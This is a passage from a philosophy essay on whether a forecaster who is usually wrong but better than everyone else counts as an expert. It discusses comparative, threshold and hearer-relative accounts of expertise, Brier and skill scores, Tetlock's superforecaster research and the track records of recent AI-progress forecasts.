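The standard could instead depend on what a person could have worked out from the evidence and methods available in 1700. This is still not a comparison with other people, since everyone alive then might have reasoned badly and fallen short. In the five-answer example, suppose that nobody, however skilled, could get more than 45 of the 100 questions right with today's evidence. The forecaster's 40 is then close to the limit, and she can reasonably claim to be an expert. If the limit is 80, she falls far short of it, even though nobody else does better.

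Making the threshold depend on the available evidence seems to be the most defensible way to keep counting Newton as an expert, but it has two problems. First, nobody knows how reliable the available evidence allows forecasts about AI to be. Second, whatever that limit is, a layperson who the forecaster persuades will still be wrong 60 times in 100. Grundmann added a threshold so that laypeople could safely defer to experts, and a threshold that varies with the evidence no longer ensures that they can.

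### Ptolemy, Gall and the AI forecaster

Grundmann considers Ptolemy an expert who was badly wrong. He thinks the phrenologist Franz Gall, by contrast, was not an expert even in his own time, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull.

Ptolemy had a higher success rate than Gall, but the more basic difference is that Ptolemy's evidence was relevant to his conclusions. Although his model wrongly put the earth at the center, he built it on observations of the planets, and it predicted roughly where they would appear in the sky. Skull shape is unrelated to personality, so no amount of care or practice could have made Gall's readings better than guesses.

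Gall's case therefore supports a threshold less strongly than Grundmann supposes. If skull shapes reveal nothing about personality, studying them didn't make Gall a better judge of it than most people, so the comparative condition may already exclude him. A threshold is needed to exclude him only if most people do worse than chance, perhaps because they share a misleading prejudice, since Gall could then beat them by guessing. Even then, a very low threshold, such as doing better than chance, would exclude him, and the forecaster with 40 right answers easily meets that threshold.

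Grundmann also says that if Ptolemy lived today, he would eventually become an expert. Grundmann may well be right, but this shows that Ptolemy had talent, which a student can have before becoming an expert. For all anyone knows, Gall would also become a good psychologist if he lived today.

An AI forecaster who predicts next year's test scores by extending the trend in past scores resembles Ptolemy. Her evidence is connected with what she predicts, even if she can't explain the trend. Someone who calculates the date of human-level AI from a quantity unconnected with progress in AI resembles Gall, however careful the calculation. The same person can resemble Ptolemy when forecasting next year's scores and Gall when forecasting AI in 2040. For distant forecasts, it's often unclear which quantities are connected with the outcome.

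A long enough record can show which of the two a forecaster resembles, though a low success rate alone can't. On questions with five possible answers, the chance of getting at least 40 out of 100 right by guessing is less than one in 200,000. With only ten questions, a guesser gets at least four right about one time in eight. These figures assume the questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. If all ten depend on how fast AI improves over the same two years, one lucky guess about the speed could make most of the answers right.

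## The hearer-relative view: what matters is who is better placed than you

The comparative and threshold conceptions define who is an expert regardless of who is asking. Some philosophers instead start with one speaker, one hearer and one question. If the speaker is better placed than the hearer to answer the question, the hearer has some reason to listen, wherever the speaker ranks in the population.

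In 2006, Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who works on testimony, defined expertise on a question relative to a particular hearer at a particular time. To count as an expert, a speaker must be so well placed that, if she formed a conscious belief about the answer, it "would almost certainly be knowledge" (quoted in Watson, *Expertise and Cognition*). She must also be better placed than the hearer to find out the answer.

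Fricker's definition therefore combines a comparison with a threshold. The comparison is easy to pass, because the speaker only has to surpass the hearer, but reaching the threshold takes much more than being right more often than wrong. The high threshold makes sense because Fricker thinks hearers must defer to experts. In a passage quoted in *Living with Ignorance*, she says that if I know someone is expert relative to me on a topic, it is "rationally mandatory" to prefer her judgment to my own. Without the threshold, a layperson would have to accept the answers of the forecaster in the five-answer example, who is wrong 60 times in 100.

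Fricker adds that the hearer needs good grounds to trust the speaker. *Living with Ignorance* is about cases where this is in doubt because the two have different interests, as may happen between a mechanic and a customer who knows nothing about cars. An employee of an AI company may know more about its next model than any outsider, but may also profit if people expect a lot from it.

Because the definition concerns single questions, a person can meet it without any general competence. Christoph Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of someone who phones from another part of the world and mentions that the sun is shining there. The caller knows this only because of where she is, yet by Fricker's definition she is an expert on that question relative to the person she calls. Likewise, someone who has seen the unpublished test scores of a new AI model is better placed than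 the best forecaster in the world to say what the model scored.

### Authorities who are not experts

Croce prefers to reserve the word "expert" for people who surpass most others. He uses "epistemic authority" for someone who is more reliable than a particular person and good at answering that person's questions. In his example, a grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe is an authority for him without being an expert on fish.

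In Croce's version of this story, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, the boy believes that fish surface to breathe once a day, at night, when nobody can catch them. The grandmother persuades him of something more reasonable. Croce requires only that her explanation fit better than the boy's with other facts about animals and gills, not that she know much about how fish breathe.

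The same person can be an authority for some people and not for others. Croce's example is the football manager José Mourinho, who is an expert in tactics no matter whom he is talking to. He is an authority for amateur coaches, but he might not be one for his former mentor, Louis van Gaal.

If surpassing the hearer were enough, a reckless person could be an authority for someone even more reckless. Croce rules this out in a footnote to each of his papers. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities*, he assumes the hearer is conscientious enough to notice evidence that other people are more conscientious than he is. Since an authority has to surpass the hearer, she can't be reckless either. In the later paper, Croce simply says that authority requires a minimum, arguably lower than the one for expertise.

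Croce takes the term "conscientiousness" from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. It means being disposed to use one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. The forecaster in the five-answer example may be as conscientious as anyone alive, so a ban on recklessness doesn't exclude her. But in another footnote Croce says it would seem unreasonable to regard someone as an authority if she is more likely to be wrong than right about whether a claim is true. This seems to exclude the forecaster, at least when the claim is that the answer she picked is right.

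The result changes if we break each of her questions into five yes-or-no questions ("Is it A?", "Is it B?" and so on). She says yes to the answer she picks and no to the other four. All five replies are right when her pick is right, and three are right when it is wrong. Over 100 questions she gives (40 × 5) + (60 × 3) = 380 right replies out of 500, or 76%. But someone who knows nothing and says no every time gets 80%. So a rule that authorities must be right more often than wrong either excludes the best forecaster or fails to exclude someone who knows nothing, depending on how we phrase the questions.

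Jäger avoids this difficulty because he doesn't think authority requires a general threshold of true belief. For him, an authority is someone in a "substantially advanced" position relative to the hearer. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, the first wouldn't normally be an authority for the second. How large the gap should be depends on the subject, what the hearer wants and how much is at stake. Jäger adds that the gap can be too large, since a layperson may be unable to follow a specialist's vocabulary or background assumptions.

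By this standard, the forecaster with 40 right answers is plausibly an authority for a member of the public who gets 20, but she may not be one for someone who follows AI closely and gets 36. Jäger calls an authority with no superiors in her field an "ultimate authority". If nobody gets more than 40, the forecaster fits this description, even though she is usually wrong.

Some philosophers make authority depend on what the hearer believes about the speaker. Two amateur forecasters who each think the other is much better would then be authorities for each other. Jäger prefers definitions that require the hearer's belief to be true, which rules this out because the two can't both be much better than each other. In one version, he also requires the hearer to believe correctly that the authority is able and prepared to help him. A forecaster who publishes only the probabilities that AI will reach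 certain scores on specialized tests may be little help to someone deciding whether to retrain for a new job, even if those probabilities are accurate.

The hearer-relative view is a good account of whom to ask. It explains why a newspaper reader and a professional forecaster can reasonably react differently to the same prediction. It is less useful for describing people publicly, because a journalist can't say how a forecaster compares with each reader. It also doesn't avoid the disagreement about thresholds. Fricker sets the minimum close to knowledge, Croce sets it lower and Jäger sets no general minimum. We still have to decide whether someone can be much better placed than the hearer but not good enough.

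### Is the dispute only about a word?

If the grandmother knows that fish breathe through gills, Fricker's definition makes her an expert on that question relative to her grandson, while Croce says she isn't an expert. But Fricker and Croce needn't disagree about what she knows or whether the boy should listen to her. They seem to be using "expert" differently, and perhaps people who hold the comparative and threshold conceptions are too.

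In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. His main example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being first north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the parties distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

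Goldman holds that "expert" is a fluid word. If he's right, one speaker could correctly call the forecaster an expert when comparing her with the public, while another could correctly deny it when asking whether her answers are usually right.

Oliver Scholz (2018), in *Symptoms of Expertise*, proposes looking for symptoms of expertise instead of a reductive definition. He takes this notion from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to describe aesthetic experience. A symptom in Goodman's sense tends to be present, along with others, in the thing it indicates, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Scholz counts understanding as an important symptom of expertise. Eder and Brössel also decline to give a definition, though their reason is that different experts are good at different cognitive tasks, and they don't want to say which tasks matter more.

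The forecaster has some plausible symptoms of expertise, such as a large lead over the public, and lacks others, such as being usually right. Scholz may not need to say more than this. Croce complains that he isn't sure how symptoms are meant to relate to necessary conditions. That matters here because the two sides disagree about whether expertise requires a minimum level of reliability. Treating reliability as a symptom means denying that it does, so Scholz's approach isn't neutral between them.

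Chalmers recommends a better way to find out whether the dispute is verbal, which is to stop using the disputed word and see what the parties still disagree about. We can describe the forecaster without the word "expert". She gets 40 questions out of 100 right, and her skill would get her about 40 in another 100. Most people get 20, and nobody gets more than 40. Any answer she picks is more likely to be wrong than right, but it is twice as likely to be right as a typical layperson's.

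Someone who agrees with Coady and someone who agrees with Grundmann can both accept all of this. If they also agree that a layperson should treat her answers as the best available guesses without believing them, they disagree only about what to call her. But one might say that a layperson should believe her because nobody else gives better answers, and the other that he should suspend judgment because she is usually wrong. They would then disagree about what reliance is justified, even if neither used the word "expert".

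Two people who agree that a layperson shouldn't believe the forecaster outright might still disagree about how far he should change his credence, or about whether her opinion should replace his own reasons or be added to them. They could also disagree about why she gets 60 questions wrong. If today's evidence doesn't allow anyone to do much better, waiting for a better forecaster would be pointless, but if she is making avoidable mistakes, waiting might make sense.

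Grundmann builds justified deference into the meaning of "expert", so he could object to setting the word aside. But he can state his main claim without it, by saying that nobody is justified in deferring to a person who is right only 40% of the time. This is more interesting than a claim about what the word means, and someone who holds the comparative conception can accept it.

Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence they disagree about. If one person thinks the forecaster gets 70 questions right and another thinks she gets 40, they disagree about a fact, even if they express it by arguing about whether she is an expert.

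Whether a dispute about expertise is merely verbal can also depend on whose expertise is in question. Historians can agree on what Newton believed, how much of it was false and how far he surpassed his contemporaries. Once they do, little is left to dispute about whether he was an expert, because nobody today has to decide whether to take his word for anything. A layperson does have to decide what to do with a living forecaster's predictions, so a dispute about whether the forecaster is an expert is less likely to be merely verbal.

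### What the label does

Even a purely verbal question can be worth arguing about, as Chalmers says of words such as "torture" and "terrorism". A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but people's attitudes to an act can change greatly if their community decides that it counts as torture. The meaning of "marriage" can also matter when a law depends on it.

Calling someone an expert also has practical effects. Grundmann observes that experts typically hold powerful and influential roles, and that their high credibility lets them advise individuals, the public and politicians. Alex Worsnip notes in *Deference to Experts* that political commentators often assume the public should listen to experts more. He thinks the deadly effects of denying established science support this view.

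Someone who has learned from such cases to trust experts may trust anyone who is called an expert. If a newspaper gives the best AI forecaster that label, he may believe her predictions as firmly as he believes his doctor, although she is wrong more often than right. This is a good reason to be careful with the label. But withholding it can also mislead, because readers told that there are no experts on the future of AI may conclude that the best forecaster's guesses are no better than their own.

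Institutions can't always avoid the word "expert", because their rules may contain it. Suppose a law requires a committee to consult experts on the future of AI before it makes a decision. On the comparative conception, the committee must hear from the best forecaster. On the threshold conception, it has nobody to consult if no forecaster reaches the threshold. The committee's lawyers would have to ask what the law is for. If it is meant to give the committee the best information available, they should read "expert" comparatively. If it is meant to let the committee act on advice without checking it, they should require a high level of reliability, even if nobody then qualifies.

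Where no rule requires a single word, writers can use more precise labels. Miranda Vilchis distinguishes an "expert-A" from an "expert-B". Philosophers can work with such labels, but newspapers are unlikely to print them. A newspaper could more helpfully report that the forecaster has been right about 40% of the time on questions where most people are right about 20% of the time.

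## Whether a real ranking can exist when nobody is reliable

An editor who prints a forecaster's record next to the public's suggests that the gap will last into next year. In the five-answer example this is true by stipulation. With real forecasters it needs evidence, and a skeptic may doubt that anyone can provide it. If nobody in a field is reliable, perhaps the top forecaster was just lucky. Whether the skeptic is right depends partly on what he means by "nobody is reliable".

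### What "nobody is reliable" can mean

He may mean that everyone is wrong more often than right. It is hard to be that bad on yes-or-no questions about rare events. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The countries had declared themselves nuclear powers in only 5 of 42 cases, so someone who knew nothing about them and always said "no" would have been right 88% of the time.

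The skeptic may instead mean that nobody does better than chance, but how well a guesser does depends on who wrote the possible answers. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of experts' forecasts, used questions with three outcomes. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economy will grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. A person who knows no economics can give each outcome a one-third probability, but she benefits from the knowledge of whoever chose the ranges, who already knew roughly how fast economies grow. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, complains that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where the chimps are imaginary ones that answer by throwing darts.

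The skeptic may instead think that nobody beats a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Or he may think everyone's forecasts are too inaccurate for some purpose, and whether they are depends on the purpose as much as on the forecasters. Or he may think everyone falls far short of what the evidence allows, as the forecaster with 40 right answers does if 80 are possible.

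Several of these standards are comparisons, although they look absolute. Doing better than chance means beating a rule that gives every answer the same probability, and a forecaster falls short of the evidence by doing worse than an ideal forecaster who uses all of it. A defender of the threshold conception can still adopt such standards, because they don't depend on how well other people forecast. But the level of accuracy they require changes with the questions.

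### Skill scores

A skill score gives the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a chosen baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse.

Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, laypeople average 0.30, and a rule that extends the current trend gets 0.18. Her skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.30, or +0.33, with laypeople as the baseline, and 1 − 0.20/0.18, or −0.11, with the trend rule as the baseline. She is much better than laypeople and slightly worse than the rule.

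The laypeople's skill score against the trend rule is −0.67, so she is still well ahead of them. Changing the baseline can move everyone above or below zero, but it can't change the order of people who answered the same questions, because it divides all their scores by the same number. Forecasters can therefore still be ranked even if a simple rule beats them all.

Psychologists disagree about experts partly because they choose different baselines. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, come from rival traditions. Researchers in Klein's tradition study people such as firefighters and nurses at work, and take the most successful practitioners as their standard. Those in Kahneman's prefer to compare professionals with a statistical model that makes the best possible use of the same information. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced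 clinicians may well be better than novices but worse than a simple formula. Klein's side would then have reason to admire the clinicians and Kahneman's side to criticize them, even if both agreed on how often the clinicians were right.

A skill score is also harder to inflate than a plain success rate. Adding 100 easy questions raised the success rate of the forecaster in the five-answer example from 40% to 70%. But a forecaster's skill score stays the same if she and the baseline both get perfect scores on the added questions, because their average Brier scores shrink in the same proportion.

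But the baseline has to be fair. For the nuclear forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues used a rule that always gave the true frequency of change for the forecast period. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so losing to the rule wouldn't show that a forecaster had overlooked anything. Even a rule that people could have used may be hard to choose. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* says geopolitics has "elusive reference classes", meaning it is unclear which past cases should supply the frequency. Someone forecasting how AI will affect jobs could start from what happened after electrification, or after the spread of personal computers, and get different baselines.

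### Luck and lasting differences

One can rank forecasters even if none of them is good, just as one can rank the players in a weak chess club. But the ranking means little unless it reflects lasting differences in ability.

Suppose 100 people each have a 30% chance of getting any question right, and each answers ten questions. They are all equally good, and on average they get three right. Yet about five of them will get six or more right by luck. A magazine could profile these five as expert forecasters. On the next ten questions they would average about three, and probably none of them would get six or more.

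Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The obvious way to test a ranking is therefore to try it on new questions, and the smaller the gap between two forecasters, the more questions the test needs. In the five-answer example, an ordinary person who averages 20 right answers would beat the best forecaster on a new set of 100 questions less than once in 1,000 tries. Someone who follows the subject closely and averages 36 would beat her about a quarter of the time, and would still beat her about 3% of the time with 1,000 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent. So it's fairly easy to show that a forecaster is better than the public, but much harder to show that she is better than other well-informed people.

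A lasting difference in scores may also have nothing to do with knowledge of the subject. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The other has strong hunches and always says 90% or 10%. He is right half the time, so he averages (0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.41. Neither can predict the tosses, but the first person will beat him year after year because she isn't overconfident. So when a forecaster has a lasting lead, we have to ask whether she can tell likely events from unlikely ones or is merely less overconfident than other people.

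### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's results in *Expert Political Judgment* were more complicated than the claim they are often cited for, that experts forecast no better than chimps with darts. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of events inside and outside their own fields. He had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number at about 28,000, presumably because it counts the three probabilities for each question as one prediction.

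The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that specialists did little or no better than well-informed people from other fields.

But Tetlock also tested a group of psychology students at Berkeley, and they did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. Caplan thinks Tetlock should have stressed this much more, because readers could take the book to mean that anyone's opinion about politics is as good as an expert's. Berkeley students are better educated than most people, so the general public would probably have done no better, although one group of students is weak evidence about the public.

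So there was a ranking, but specialist knowledge hardly affected it. Gardner and Tetlock say that the benefits of knowledge level off at around the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers and magazines, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing. Compared with the public, Tetlock's specialists may well have been experts at forecasting politics, but if so, the well-informed people from other fields were too.

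Tetlock also found differences among the experts. Those he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of themselves, while the foxes drew on many sources and often changed their minds. The hedgehogs did much worse than chance, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules too. Jason Collins reports that the foxes were both better calibrated and better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, so their lead didn't come only from being more cautious.

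The foxes' lead doesn't look like luck either. According to LeCompte's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, people who did better on short-range questions also did better on long-range ones and on questions outside their fields. However, Tetlock compared his forecasters in many ways, including their politics and qualifications, and a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. Picking out the best forecasters first and then tracking their later results would give better evidence.

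### What the superforecasters added

Tetlock later got the chance to do this. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that an American intelligence agency began in 2011. The earlier forecasters were anonymous volunteers with little reason to try hard, but in this contest five research teams competed openly on more than 200 questions. Most concerned events between a month and a year away, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains, and the organizers picked questions for which a sensible forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

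Each year Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them into elite groups. The superforecasters showed no regression toward the mean from one year to the next, although some researchers the team consulted had predicted that they soon would because their success was luck.

The superforecasters' success may not have been entirely due to lasting ability. They were given a flattering title and talented teammates, and both may have offset some of the drop in accuracy as their luck ran out. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and propose experiments to test how well superforecasters would do without the title. But better working conditions, including teamwork, improved accuracy by only about 10% in the tournament, so teammates probably explain only part of the result.

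The superforecasters' lead is real but not enormous. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives figures from ForecastBench, which awards forecasters 50 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. A typical superforecaster gets 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. Going by Harford's explanation of the scale, these correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14, so the superforecaster has a skill score of about +0.30 relative to the ordinary person. On the points scale, though, both are closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score.

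The lead may also disappear for more distant events. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters could predict events 400 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters could predict events 80 days ahead. But he also said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance five years ahead, and that those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation.

Goldman calls the superforecasters' superiority in this research relatively modest, but he still regards them as legitimate. He also considers forecasting unusually difficult, so failures at it are no reason to doubt expertise on the past or on the laws of physics. But this doesn't defend claims to expertise about the future.

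### Nuclear weapons and borders

The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that Tetlock's remark about five years is too pessimistic for some subjects. Besides the nuclear questions, he had asked in 1997 which countries' borders would change. The researchers scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and counted people as experts if they had studied the subject professionally. The table compares their average Brier scores with the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of such changes. The skill scores are calculated from these figures.

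| Forecasters | Brier score | Rule's score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | +0.56 |
| Others, on nuclear questions | 0.057 | 0.076 | +0.25 |
| Border experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | +0.24 |
| Others, on border questions | 0.092 | 0.128 | +0.28 |

The nuclear experts were clearly ahead of the others, while the border experts were slightly behind, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The nuclear experts and the others were both almost perfectly calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' lead came from the right kind of skill, a greater ability to pick out the countries that would go on to test weapons.

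But the study counted only 15 people as nuclear experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. A ranking that depends on so few events is only weak evidence of who would do better next time.

### Which subjects allow skill

Kahneman and Klein argue that skill develops in a subject only under two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, signs regularly connected with what the person is trying to judge. Second, the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. By contrast, public information is unlikely to reveal how a stock will do, since the price would already reflect it.

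Cues can be valid without making anyone reliable. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because a skilled player learns to recognize favorable bets, even though she loses many of them. The best forecaster in the five-answer example could likewise be skilled and still often be wrong.

Experience without good feedback can make things worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

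These conditions also help explain why researchers have reached different conclusions about experts. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) observed that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied fields like physics. Kahneman and Klein report that, on his lists, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts did poorly. Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the things they judged didn't keep changing.

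Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Similarly, someone who forecasts AI test scores gets feedback to learn from within months, but she has had none yet on her forecasts about 2040.

Both conditions concern intuition, but a forecaster can also calculate. She may extend a trend competently without having seen hundreds of similar trends play out, although, like Ptolemy, she still needs evidence connected to what she predicts.

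Kahneman and Klein go too far in saying that Tetlock's experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than "untrained readers of newspapers", and in inferring that the task is "simply impossible". The non-specialists who matched the experts were educated professionals, and the students, who were closer to being untrained, did far worse. The nuclear experts' lead over 25 years is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the task is impossible. The poor record of intelligence analysts on Shanteau's list doesn't show that their subject is hopeless either, because the intelligence community chose the questions on which the superforecasters kept their lead.

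### When unreliable people can include experts

Someone can consistently forecast better than others even if everyone is usually wrong, does worse than a simple rule and falls far short of what the evidence allows. This requires cues that help without making anyone reliable, and some people must use them better than others. If the subject contains no usable cues, as with coin tosses, nobody can be an expert on what will happen. If everyone uses the cues equally well, nobody stands out, which seems to be roughly what Tetlock found when he compared specialists with well-informed people from other fields.

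The comparative conception faces a bigger problem if most people do worse than chance, because even Gall could then beat them by guessing. This may happen in politics. In *Expert Political Judgment*, someone who assigned a probability of one third to every outcome would have beaten the Berkeley students by a wide margin without knowing anything about the world.

A comparative view based on accuracy can exclude her only by requiring that an expert's lead come from telling likely events from unlikely ones. That requirement is an absolute standard, though a low one.

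## What the records of AI forecasters show

Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates that we can check them against what happened and compare the forecasters with the public and with simple rules. This was hardly possible until recently. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates conflicted with one another and looked much like the non-experts' dates, and both groups most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. But many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study couldn't show who was right.

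### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The institute published the scores that September.

Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated laypeople scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

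Both groups were far more accurate than the public. But this figure covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that either group had as large a lead on AI. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. If members of the public gave such events too high a probability, part of the gap may come from their overconfidence rather than from knowing less about the subjects.

The same questions explain why individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because the unlikely events didn't happen and many of the other quantities changed slowly. AI, however, changed quickly, and the table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

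| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The percentages for the three tests are presumably the chance that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, and those for the Olympiad are presumably the chance of a gold medal by 2025. If so, we can treat all four as yes-or-no forecasts of things that happened. The experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, while someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

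That comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. "A score at least as high as the actual one" is an event that someone can define only after seeing the score, and it always happens. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.33 on events defined this way, but both groups still did much worse.

Four results are also a small sample, and these four are closely related. If a superforecaster is well calibrated, the actual result should land in the top fifth of her probability distribution about one time in five. If the questions were independent, all four results would land there only about once in 600 times. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one independent result than to four.

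The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though it isn't clear that this was because they knew more about it. In climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow.

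### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back at 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to eighteen months.

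Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

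This ranking is weaker evidence than the tournament's scores, because the groups didn't all answer the same questions and company leaders seldom give probabilities. A period of unexpectedly fast progress also favors anyone who always predicts fast progress. Company leaders would probably have come last in a slow period, though their access to unpublished results may help them forecast the next few months.

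A forecast can also be too fast in one respect and too slow in another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research especially quickly. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it describes. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

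The biggest errors concerned mathematics. According to Todd, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

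In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, but one correct prediction could easily be luck.

### The expert panel

The best continuing record is probably the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This looks better than the researchers' forecast of 2054. If the September 2026 solution holds up, the panel's forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 as a yes-or-no forecast, although the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

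The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted in a comment on that article that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' error was still large, but a score based on so few problems can jump suddenly.

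Individual forecasts also differ widely from the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even when the median is far too low, some members of the panel may be forecasting well. It will take many more questions to find out who they are and whether they keep outperforming the others.

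In the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. One question concerned a measure by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. When the survey began, the best result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts:

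| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

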